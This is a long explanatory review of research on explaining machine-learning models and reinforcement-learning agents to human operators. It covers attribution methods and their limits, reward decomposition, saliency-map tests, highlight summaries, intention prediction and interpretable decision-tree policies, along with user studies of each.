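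The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a news classifier, they looked at the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words appeared in both lists at the same rank. The results for images depended on how finely the methods divided the picture. LIME and a version of SHAP both scored whole patches and ranked them almost identically (a correlation of 0.90). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, both scored single pixels, and their rankings were unrelated (a correlation of 0.001).

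Part of the reason is that the methods measure different things. Suppose the threat score varies smoothly as 0.1 + 0.2s + 0.1h + 0.4sh, where s and h run from 0 to 1 for speed and heading. This formula reproduces all four values in the table. Integrated Gradients then gives 0.4 and 0.3, the same as the Shapley values, but the plain gradient at the actual case gives 0.6 and 0.5. Both results are correct, because Integrated Gradients divides up the rise from the baseline, while the plain gradient measures the effect of a small change from the actual case.

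Practitioners rarely resolved disagreements on such grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people with machine learning experience. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that different methods agree about it. This would spare users some confusion, but methods can agree and still be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares several methods' scores for features inside a neural network with the measured effects of changing those features directly. How closely the methods agreed with each other did not predict how closely they matched those effects.

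*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated. If speed and altitude carry nearly the same information, one good model may rely on speed and an equally good one on altitude. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then put speed first for one and altitude first for the other, so it can't be stable across both. An operator might therefore see the top reason change after retraining even though the system performs just as well as before. A faithful ranking can avoid this only by leaving the two inputs unranked, which makes it incomplete.

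### When scores are no better than guessing

Attributions can be worthless for predicting what the machine would do if an input changed, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Operators are likely to use them this way. If speed has a large positive score, it seems natural to conclude that a slightly faster aircraft would look more threatening.

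Their theorem concerns a user who has only the scores and must choose between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the present case, such as "the output rises with speed" and "the output falls with speed". It holds under these conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline.
- The method is also linear. If a model just adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.
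- The model could be any member of a fairly rich class, which must include functions made of a few straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks qualify.
- The input can vary continuously around the present case, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.

Call the user's chance of accepting "rises" when it is true the specificity, and the chance of rejecting it when "falls" is true the sensitivity, taking the worst model in each case. The theorem states that

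specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit, so the scores are no improvement on a coin.

A model with one input shows why. Completeness forces the score to equal f(x), the output for the present case, minus the average output on the baseline. If the input is a contact's speed, someone could change the model only at speeds far from the present one, which would shift the average and could give the score any value. A contact at 450 knots might get a high score for speed because it is much more threatening than a stationary one, even though the output near 450 falls as speed rises, because faster contacts are usually airliners. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

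Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the scores are more reliable on real networks than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to judge whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output responds to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was near chance on images.

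The theorem still allows some uses of the common methods. If the model is a plain weighted sum, they recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the gradient gives the right answer. A Shapley value also keeps its literal meaning, which is a share of the difference from the baseline.

The most reliable alternative is to vary the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where an X-ray might carry a watermark, and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in those pixels could move the output by more than 1%, catching over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For a single input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection after only five runs. An operator who wonders what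 would happen if the aircraft turned away is asking about one input, so the display could show the recalculated threat score.

### Agents whose reasons lie ahead

Attribution works most naturally for a single prediction, such as a diagnosis. But an agent's action is one step in a long sequence, and its purpose may be to bring about a result many steps later. Beechey and colleagues distinguish between explaining an agent's behaviour (the probability that it takes an action), the outcome (the reward it goes on to collect) and a prediction of that outcome.

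They illustrate the difference with a vehicle that follows road signs. At one junction the arrow points right and the vehicle turns right, although the route to the left is just as long. Without the arrow it would turn at random, so the arrow raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1 and gets a behaviour score of 0.5. Its outcome score is zero, because the vehicle earns 8 points either way. At the next junction a wrong turn would take the vehicle off the map. Hiding the arrow there would cut the expected reward from 9 to 4, so the outcome score is 5, though the behaviour score is still 0.5. An operator who saw only behaviour scores would think the two signs equally important.

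Earlier work often did not make this distinction clear. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the same researchers showed that scores for an agent's value function, its estimate of future reward, have no relation to how the agent acts or performs. Scores for its policy explain its decisions, but not how well those decisions turn out.

Outcome scores take a lot of computation, because the software must work out how the rest of the task would go with each combination of inputs hidden, for every situation the agent might meet. They also go out of date when the policy changes. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train additional networks to estimate the scores across all situations, and these networks can keep learning alongside the agent. The paper proves that the estimates would be exact if the networks were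 flexible enough and perfectly trained. Any real network will fall short of that, so the operator would be relying on a learned system's estimates to explain the agent.

Even an exact outcome score covers only what the agent observes now. A score of 5 for the arrow indicates that the sign was worth following, but the operator wouldn't learn from it that the other road leaves the map.

### Thousands of interacting words

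A language model's input can contain thousands of tokens (words and word fragments), and their meaning depends heavily on how they are combined. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, which looks like a mistake unless the reader realises that the two words work as a pair.

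Software could score combinations instead, but a text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Earlier methods for scoring combinations could handle only about 20 inputs. SPEX can handle about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It masks carefully chosen sets of words, records the model's outputs and identifies the important combinations with a technique that engineers use to correct errors in radio signals. On long texts, its scores were up to 20% better than single-word scores at predicting the model's output when random parts of the text were missing.

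Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate an error. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is rolling away from the people on the track, so nobody needs to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the word "trolley", which does little to explain it. SPEX found that both occurrences of "trolley", in combination with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model toward the wrong answer. This suggests that the model was responding to the famous version of the puzzle.

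This is a better diagnosis, but producing one can take tens of thousands of runs of the model, and the method can fail if many combinations matter. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), is about as faithful with a tenth of the runs. The same paper found that the output still differs from what a person would recognise as a reason. People asked to mark the relevant evidence had produced a flat list of words, whereas these methods produce logical combinations. Kang and colleagues also concede that the combinations can be slow to read, which would be a serious drawback for an analyst with a queue of reports.

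Reasoning traces also make inputs harder to score. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) explains that part of the input can affect an answer directly or through the text the model writes before answering. If a model reads the date on a sighting report, writes that the sighting is too old to matter, and then dismisses the report, a method that examines only the last step may attribute the dismissal to the model's own sentence and miss the influence of the date.

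*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores the prompt's effect on the whole response, including the reasoning. The software runs the model twice on the same stored response, once with the real prompt and once with the chosen words replaced by an end-of-text marker. It measures how much less probable the response becomes, then works backwards through the network, dividing this difference at every step so that the word scores add up to it. Words that made the response less probable get negative scores. When two quantities inside the network change together, the software usually splits their joint effect equally, as the Shapley formula did with speed and heading, so its scores can also hide interactions.

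Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with other methods on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, by masking the highest-scoring words first and measuring how quickly the response became improbable. DeltaTrace did best on 10 of 13 tasks. On questions that required several facts, its top-ranked sentences included all the necessary ones 85% of the time, against 75% for FlashTrace, another recent method. An older method did better, at 88%. Sixteen explanations took about 11 seconds in total, a wait an analyst could tolerate.

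These scores are a less certain guide to the model's normal behaviour. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effect of altering the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in that way. DeltaTrace's tests address only the first condition. A prompt full of end-of-text markers is unlike ordinary writing, so some of the measured drop may come from the unusual text rather than the missing information. The scores also apply to one fixed response and can't show what the model would have written instead. To find out whether the model would still flag a ship without a particular report, an analyst can delete the report and run the model again.

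## Explaining agents that learned by trial and error

In the road-sign example, an attribution could show that the arrow mattered but not that the other road led off the map. An operator who asks why a vehicle made a turn usually wants to know what was wrong with the alternative. To explain that, researchers use what the agent has learned about the consequences of each action.

Many reinforcement-learning agents store this as an action value, written Q(s, a). It is the reward the agent can expect to collect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on:

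Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

E means the average over everything that might happen, and γ is again the discount on later rewards. The agent takes the action with the highest value. If the paved road is worth 7 points and the farm track 7.5, the vehicle takes the track.

The operator learns little from these two numbers, since the track might be faster or just safer. The operator also can't tell from them what would have had to be different for the vehicle to stay on the road, or how it will handle a flooded ford next week. Researchers have developed separate methods for explaining an action, its alternatives and the agent's overall behaviour.

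### Splitting a value into reasons

Designers usually build a reward by adding up separate items. The reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 combined more than ten, including kills, deaths and net worth. Ordinary training mixes them into a single number. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep them apart, so that the agent learns one action value for each type of reward and chooses by their sum. For the vehicle, this might be

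Q(s, a) = Q_mission(s, a) + Q_fuel(s, a) + Q_risk(s, a)

Suppose route A is the paved road and route B is the farm track.

| | Mission | Fuel | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 20 | −4 | −9 | 7 |
| Route B | 17 | −5 | −4.5 | 7.5 |
| B minus A | −3 | −1 | +4.5 | +0.5 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. The track is worse for the mission and uses more fuel, but the vehicle takes it because it is much less risky.

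With ten types of reward, this row would be too long for a busy person to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which software can work out in two steps. First it adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 3 + 1 = 4, and looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. The risk advantage of 4.5 is enough on its own.

The second step finds the disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary. The software adds up the chosen advantages, leaves out the smallest, and finds the fewest disadvantages that together exceed what remains. Here there is only one advantage, so nothing remains and any single disadvantage is enough. The software reports the largest, which is mission. The operator would read that route B's lower risk outweighs all its disadvantages, and that the main disadvantage is to the mission.

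The second step matters more when there are several advantages. Suppose the designers had split risk into the risk of a crash (+2.5) and the risk of getting stuck (+2). Neither alone outweighs 4, so the explanation has to include both. Without the smaller one, only 2.5 would remain, which is less than the mission loss of 3. The vehicle's behaviour is the same in both versions, so the length of the explanation depends partly on how the designers divided the reward.

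An operator can use the table to see when the vehicle's priorities are wrong for the day. If the mission matters twice as much as the designers assumed, the mission loss becomes 6 and route A comes out ahead by 2.5 points. But the operator can't check the forecasts as easily. The original margin is only half a point, so an error in the risk estimate slightly larger than that would reverse the choice. The short version also leaves out fuel, which an operator with a nearly empty tank would want to know about.

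*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that explanations of this kind may help lay people understand how an agent's objectives affect its decisions, but that people need more than this to act on them. One thing they leave out is when the outcomes are expected. A risk of −9 could mean a dangerous bridge in two minutes or a small danger spread over three hours, and an operator who can change the route later would treat these differently. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, address this by describing an action's expected outcomes at each future step. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* splits the expected reward by when it should arrive, and reports that developers can retrain existing Atari game agents to produce this split with little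 effect on their play.

### Forecasts that match the agent's behaviour

The parts of an action value are useful only if they predict what the agent will do. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that two earlier training methods could produce parts that predict this incorrectly.

One of them, called HRA, trains each part of the agent's estimated value as though the agent will later pursue only one type of reward. The researchers tried it in a small grid world containing gold and a treasure chest, where taking the treasure ends the game. The agent stopped directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until time ran out. One part of its value was calculated as though it would go back for the gold, and another as though it would take the treasure. The sum included both rewards, so waiting had a higher estimated value than taking the treasure.

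The other method, decomposed SARSA, learns the value of the way the agent behaves during training, when it sometimes moves at random to explore. The random moves stop when training ends, but the estimates still include their consequences.

Juozapaitis and colleagues corrected both faults with a change to the update rule. After each step, training moves the estimate for reward type c towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

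where r_c is the reward of that type, s′ is the new situation, and a⁺ is the action with the highest total value there. Every part therefore forecasts the same future, in which the agent does what is best overall. They proved that the estimates become exact when the agent keeps a separate table entry for every situation and action. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, although in the grid world the estimates from a simple network came very close to the true values.

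The separate parts also helped developers find faults. In a simulated moon landing, the agent's decisions near the ground depended mostly on bonuses designers had added to guide training, such as one for slow descent, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. Another agent, trained with HRA, predicted a large positive reward from an item that could only be negative, which helped the researchers find an error in training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate separately, and also presents it as a tool for developers.

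### The first Oregon State experiment

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether these explanations help people who aren't developers. The Oregon State University team recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course, most of them experienced players of strategy games. The participants watched an agent that controlled a tank and had to choose which of four areas to attack. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage.

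The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw bars showing the expected reward of each type, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and the fourth saw no explanation. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did and any explanation assigned to their group. At the end, they wrote down how they thought the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their answers.

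People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The difference between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who didn't was also significant (p = 0.012), but the same difference for saliency maps was not (p = 0.086). The scores may overstate how much the reward bars helped, because participants earned a quarter of the marks for writing that the agent tries to maximize its score, which the bars made obvious. Of the 46 people who mentioned this, 36 had seen the bars.

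The predictions are a stricter test of a person's mental model, and no type of explanation consistently led to the most accurate ones. Accuracy varied widely between decisions and did not improve with practice. At the fourth decision, 77% of participants guessed wrong, mostly because they expected the agent to attack a nearby tank. About two thirds of those who guessed right had seen reward bars. At the tenth, everyone who had seen only reward bars guessed wrong. At three other decisions, people who saw both bars and maps did worst, and people who saw no explanation did best. People who saw both also took longer than expected from the delays that bars and maps each caused separately, and some complained of having too much to consider.

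The team later summed up the result as "no clear winner". This agent had learned by decomposed SARSA, so the result doesn't show that reward bars don't work. Its bars showed heavy penalties for hitting allies even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes hit allies at random during training. Once trained, it avoided attacking allies whenever it had another option, so the bars accurately displayed the numbers the agent used, but those numbers were poor forecasts. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

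### What a game agent seems to be watching

The tutorial in that experiment told participants to think of a saliency map as showing where the AI's eyes fall. Researchers often read the maps the same way. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about game agents that were based on saliency maps. Forty of these were explanations of the agent's behaviour, but the original researchers had backed up only three with further evidence.

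Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations by changing the game. The best known comes from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, where it destroys many bricks. A saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, the highlight changed depending on where the tunnel was, even when they moved the ball and paddle too.

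The second test used the maze game Amidar, where the maps often highlighted the on-screen score. The researchers kept the displayed score constant, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent played worse, sometimes much worse, yet the highlights hardly changed. So the maps had correctly highlighted something that affected the agent, but they didn't show how it did so. In the third test, enemies near the player seemed to light up more, but the researchers measured 1,000 frames and found no consistent relationship between distance and brightness. Moving the enemies closer didn't change their brightness either.

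Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations, which someone must then test. An operator watching a live saliency map can't change the agent's surroundings to test an explanation. The study covered only one trained agent in each of two games, so its results don't show how often such explanations are wrong.

### Answers to "why not?"

A "why not" question asks for a comparison with something that didn't happen. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues answer such questions with a causal model of the agent's world. A person first draws a graph of what affects what. In their simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, building supply depots allows a larger army, and a larger army destroys more enemy units and buildings. Software then estimates the size of each effect by running a regression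 on the agent's recorded experience.

To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the software follows the graph from that action to the final goals and reports the first and last links. For "why not build barracks?", it also uses the estimated effects to work out when barracks would have been the better choice, and reports how that case differs from the actual one. In the worked example, the agent has one depot, and the comparison case has three. The software's answer is that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The answer omits the numbers one and three, which would have helped a user predict when the agent would switch to barracks.

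Madumal and colleagues tested the method on 120 people recruited online, in four equal groups. After watching clips and asking questions about them, participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They earned two points for a right answer and one for "I don't know", so answering "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16. People given no explanations did barely better than that, averaging 8.53. People told only which variables an action would affect averaged 8.97, and people given causal explanations averaged 10.90, significantly more than either of those groups. People given a more detailed causal version averaged 10.20, which was not significantly better than no explanation. None of the explanations significantly affected trust.

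This is good evidence that a short causal account can improve a mental model, at least of a simple agent. The account's main weakness is that it comes from a model of the game, and the agent may have chosen its action for other reasons. As a partial check, Madumal and colleagues used the estimated effects to predict the agent's actions. The predictions were right up to 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, but no more than 56.9% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker. Someone also has to draw the graph, which is much easier for a game with nine variables than for a vehicle on open ground.

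### Agents that plan ahead

The StarCraft agent needed a separate causal model because it was model-free, meaning it had learned which actions bring high rewards without learning to predict their results. A model-based agent learns to predict the results of actions and uses those predictions to plan. Its plan already contains the alternatives it compared, so software can display them directly.

The Oregon State team turned to such an agent after the first experiment. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues suspected that people had struggled to form a coherent picture of the first agent because it had no coherent model of its own. The new agent played a version of StarCraft, and its display showed a tree of possible moves and the game states it predicted would follow. Eleven students used this display, and eleven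 used a version for a model-free agent, which showed only the options. The first group made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the second made 20. This is encouraging, but a larger display gives people more to comment on, and the count doesn't measure whether the comments were right.

The researchers noticed that these participants had to invent their own way of using the explanations. The researchers therefore adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s. Before a decision, the participant writes down what should happen. Afterwards, they record what happened, why, and what they would change.

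In the next experiment, all the participants saw the same explanations while looking for ten known flaws in the agent's reasoning, but only some followed the review procedure. Those who did filed 13.2 problem reports on average, against 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the ten flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Since both groups had the same explanations, the procedure must have made the difference. It is too slow to use during a fast mission but would suit a debriefing.

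### Choosing which moments to show

An operator who is deciding what to delegate needs to know how the agent behaves in general. Watching it work is one way to find out, but a self-driving car may spend an hour in traffic without doing anything informative. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, present a program that picks out short clips in which the agent's choice matters most. It rates the importance of a situation s as

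I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

which is the gap between the best and worst available actions. At a ford where crossing is worth −20 and waiting is worth 7, the importance is 27. The program runs the agent in simulation, keeps the most important moments and adds a little of what came before and after. A second version replaces a clip only with a more important one of a similar situation, which prevents the summary from showing nearly the same scene five times.

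Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man for different lengths of time, then asked people to choose between pairs of them after watching five clips of each. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with important clips as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled people because the best agent took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the more varied summaries helped further when the two agents were close in skill.

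People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they made better choices with important clips than with random ones, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people don't realise what a short summary leaves out.

The measure of importance has flaws too. If the only options are routes A and B, the turn onto the farm track has an importance of 0.5, so the program would probably leave out the decision that puzzled the operator. If the options include driving into the river, every moment near the water will look important, even though the trained vehicle would never drive in. The values also come from the agent, so if it is badly trained, a dangerous situation may not score as important. Finally, five dramatic clips don't show how often such moments occur.

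### Predicting a teammate's next moves

During a shared task, an operator may care less about an agent's reasons than about what it will do next. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate neural network to predict an agent's next three actions from the last ten steps of a live game. The network learns from recordings of the agent with other artificial players and needs no access to the agent's workings. Arrows on the screen show the person the predicted path. This is display transparency, since the arrows don't explain why the agent makes those moves.

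The test used Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup in a shared kitchen and can block each other's way. Wang and colleagues divided 87 people into groups that saw the network's predictions, random predictions or none. Each person played in five kitchens with two agents, one trained only with copies of itself and the other with more varied partners. The real predictions raised scores significantly in four kitchens, with either agent. In the fifth, one player could cook while the other served, so their paths rarely crossed and they had little to coordinate. Random predictions did not help, which suggests the benefit came from the information and not just from having arrows on the screen.

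Players with real predictions also said they could predict the agent's intentions better, though this was a self-rating and not a test such as SAGAT. The network was less accurate with people than with artificial partners in most cases. With the first agent in the most complicated kitchen, its accuracy fell from 76% to 60%, probably because people did things that never appeared in the recordings. If developers retrained the agent, they would also need to retrain the network on new recordings, or it would keep predicting the agent's old behaviour.

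Agents can also announce their intentions. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) used an Overcooked agent whose upper level picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and whose lower level carries it out. The researchers turned these subtasks into short messages, which some of their 38 participants read and others heard. People who received messages averaged 114 points per game and those who received none averaged 125, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect.

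The messages were faithful, because the subtask did control the agent's movements, but one player complained that the agent kept saying one thing and doing another. The upper level chose a subtask again at every step of the game, so each message described only the current choice, not a plan the agent would keep to. People who heard the messages felt a weaker bond with the agent than those who read them or received none. Fernandes and Sardinha think that speech made people expect the agent to do what it said. Another player wanted to divide up the work with the agent, but it had no way to agree to this.

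### Teams of several learned agents

When an operator directs several agents, the division of work among them needs explaining. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies reward decomposition to cooperating agents that adjust video compression. It builds on methods that combine the agents' separate values into one value for the team. In the simplest case, the team's value is the sum of the agents' values, and each agent's value is a sum over types of reward.

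Suppose a drone and a truck could each go ahead to inspect a bridge. The table shows what each would gain or lose by going instead of waiting.

| | Mission | Fuel | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | +6 | −1 | −2 | +3 |
| Truck | +2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |

The drone goes and the truck waits, because the truck would gather less information about the bridge, use more fuel and run a greater risk. An operator can see which vehicle does what and why.

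Adding the agents' separate values can give the wrong total when one agent's contribution depends on what another does. Suppose, ignoring fuel and risk, that inspecting the bridge is worth 10 points whichever vehicle does it, and a second inspection adds nothing. If each vehicle's trip is valued at 10, the total is 20 when both go, but the true value is still 10. No pair of separate values gives the right total in every case, so the software needs a more complicated way to combine them, and the operator can no longer find the reasons by reading a table.

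Another approach is to ask how the team would have done if only one agent had acted differently. Developers already use this comparison in training to work out how much credit each agent deserves. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one such method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients. The comparison can mislead when used as an explanation. If both vehicles inspect the bridge, the team would lose nothing by keeping either one back, so each gets a score of zero. An operator who read the two zeros separately might recall both vehicles, leaving the bridge uninspected.

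## Machine teammates built with readable rules

Reward bars, causal graphs and highlight clips all describe an agent whose policy nobody can read. Designers can instead give the agent a policy that people can read, usually a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. A tree for the vehicle might amount to three lines:

- If the bridge ahead is clear, stay on the paved road.
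- If the bridge is blocked and the ground beside the road is dry, take the farm track.
- If the bridge is blocked and the ground is wet, stop and call the operator.

An operator who has read these lines knows why the vehicle turned off, what would have kept it on the road, and what it will do after a week of rain. The explanation is faithful, as MYCIN's was, but it has the same gap, because the tree doesn't show why dry ground is the right test. If a neural network turns the camera image into the entry "bridge blocked", a shadow can still cause a false entry, and the operator will then read an accurate explanation of a decision based on a mistake.

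### The case for doing without explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against explaining a black box when a readable model would do the job. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the simpler model matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. So the simpler model must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misleads the user in one case out of ten.

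The imitation can also match the original model's outputs while using different inputs. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

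Rudin calls it a myth that readable models perform worse, at least for data in tables whose columns mean something to people. That belief is the usual objection to readable models, and DARPA's chart of the trade-off implied it. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance much more by reading the models, noticing faults in the data and correcting them.

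Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting rearrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. A judge who reads the list can see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that COMPAS ignores it too. An operator who hears a flood warning on the radio likewise has to know whether the vehicle's policy already takes flooding into account.

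A program called CORELS found the three rules by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, a rule is included only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, although it took less than a minute for the Florida data. Rudin accepts that readable models can need more computing and more of an expert's time.

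Her evidence comes mostly from single predictions based on a few named facts. She concedes that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some readability into those models without losing accuracy. A vehicle's policy is even further from her examples because it makes thousands of choices, each of which affects the situations it faces next. Only experiments with agents can show whether readable policies perform worse there.

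### Copying a network into a tree

Developers who already have a good neural network can train a decision tree to imitate it. The obvious method is to record the network at work and fit a tree to the recordings. But the tree will sometimes make a small error that leads to a situation the network never encountered, and the recordings don't show what to do there.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoid this with a method called VIPER, which lets the tree take control during training:

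1. The latest tree performs the task several times. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network does it.
2. The network labels every situation that came up with the action it would have taken.
3. Software adds these examples to all the earlier ones and draws a sample, favouring situations where a wrong action would be costly.
4. A standard tree-fitting program builds a new tree from the sample, and the cycle starts again. At the end, the developers keep the best tree.

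The sampling weight is almost the measure of importance that Amir and Amir used to choose video clips, except that V(s), the expected reward from following the network, replaces the value of the best action:

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

With a weight of 27 for the ford and 0.5 for the turn onto the farm track, VIPER would be 54 times as likely to draw an example from the ford as from the turn, so the tree would match the network more closely at the ford.

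The weighting makes trees much smaller. A tree that plays the video game Pong perfectly needed 769 nodes (tests and final actions) with VIPER and 7,967 with the older method VIPER builds on. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are still not the best possible for their size. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to teams of several agents.

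But 769 nodes is far too many for a person to keep in mind, and that tree played a game described by seven numbers instead of raw pixels. A tree that controlled a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. Software could show the operator only the short list of tests behind the current action. The operator would then know why the robot took that action, but not what it would do next.

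Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees that a computer could check, whether or not a person could read them. For a simplified version of Pong, they extracted a tree with 31 nodes and had a program search for any starting position from which it would lose. The program found one with the ball near the edge of the screen, where the paddle oscillated and could miss it. They added one test at the top of the tree, ran the search again and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The search took less than five seconds. Neural networks are much harder to check. For the full game, the researchers measured how far the inputs could change before the player's action changed. This took under three seconds per case for the tree, but for a network, one of the five cases was still unfinished after an hour.

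The original network did not have the fault at the edge of the screen, so copying introduced it. A copied tree therefore explains the system's behavior faithfully only if the tree itself is in control. If the network stays in control while the operator reads the tree, Rudin's objection applies in full.

### Training the tree itself

Developers can avoid the copying step by training the tree directly, but standard reinforcement learning doesn't work on trees. It improves a policy by making tiny changes in whatever direction raises the reward. A tiny change to a tree's threshold for "wet ground" usually has no effect, though occasionally it switches the vehicle to a different road, so the training program has no information about which way to move the threshold.

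Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, solve this with a differentiable decision tree, in which each test starts out as a smooth curve:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w holds a weight for each input, b is a threshold, and α sets how steep the curve is. The result y, between 0 and 1, is the share of the decision that goes down one branch, and the rest goes down the other.

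The agents in this work play Overcooked, the cooking game from the intention-prediction experiments. Suppose a test has two inputs, whether the soup is ready (weight 3) and whether the person is holding a dish (weight 0.5), with b = 1 and α = 1. If the soup is ready and the person has no dish, y is 0.88, so 88% of the decision goes down one branch and 12% down the other. Training can adjust these numbers gradually, but they are hard for a person to interpret because every test mixes all the inputs and every leaf (the end of a branch) contributes a little to every action.

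The software therefore converts each test to a hard yes-or-no question whenever the agent acts. It keeps a single input, such as whether the soup is ready, and rounds the result to 0 or 1. To adjust the weights, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth curve. The agent follows the readable tree throughout training, so nobody has to translate a finished network into rules afterward.

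Each leaf assigns probabilities to high-level actions, such as fetching an onion. Training penalizes leaves that spread their probability over many actions. Leaves with only one action might have been easier to understand, but trees with such leaves did not learn to play as well.

Paleja and colleagues also found that large trees learned better than small ones, so they started with 256 leaves and pruned afterwards. Pruning removes branches the agent can never reach. If one test has established that the soup is ready, a later test of the same fact has only one possible answer, so the branch for the other answer can be cut. Pruning doesn't change the agent's behavior, but it left the tree for one kitchen with only two leaves, which made the whole policy a single yes-or-no question, and the tree for the other kitchen with three.

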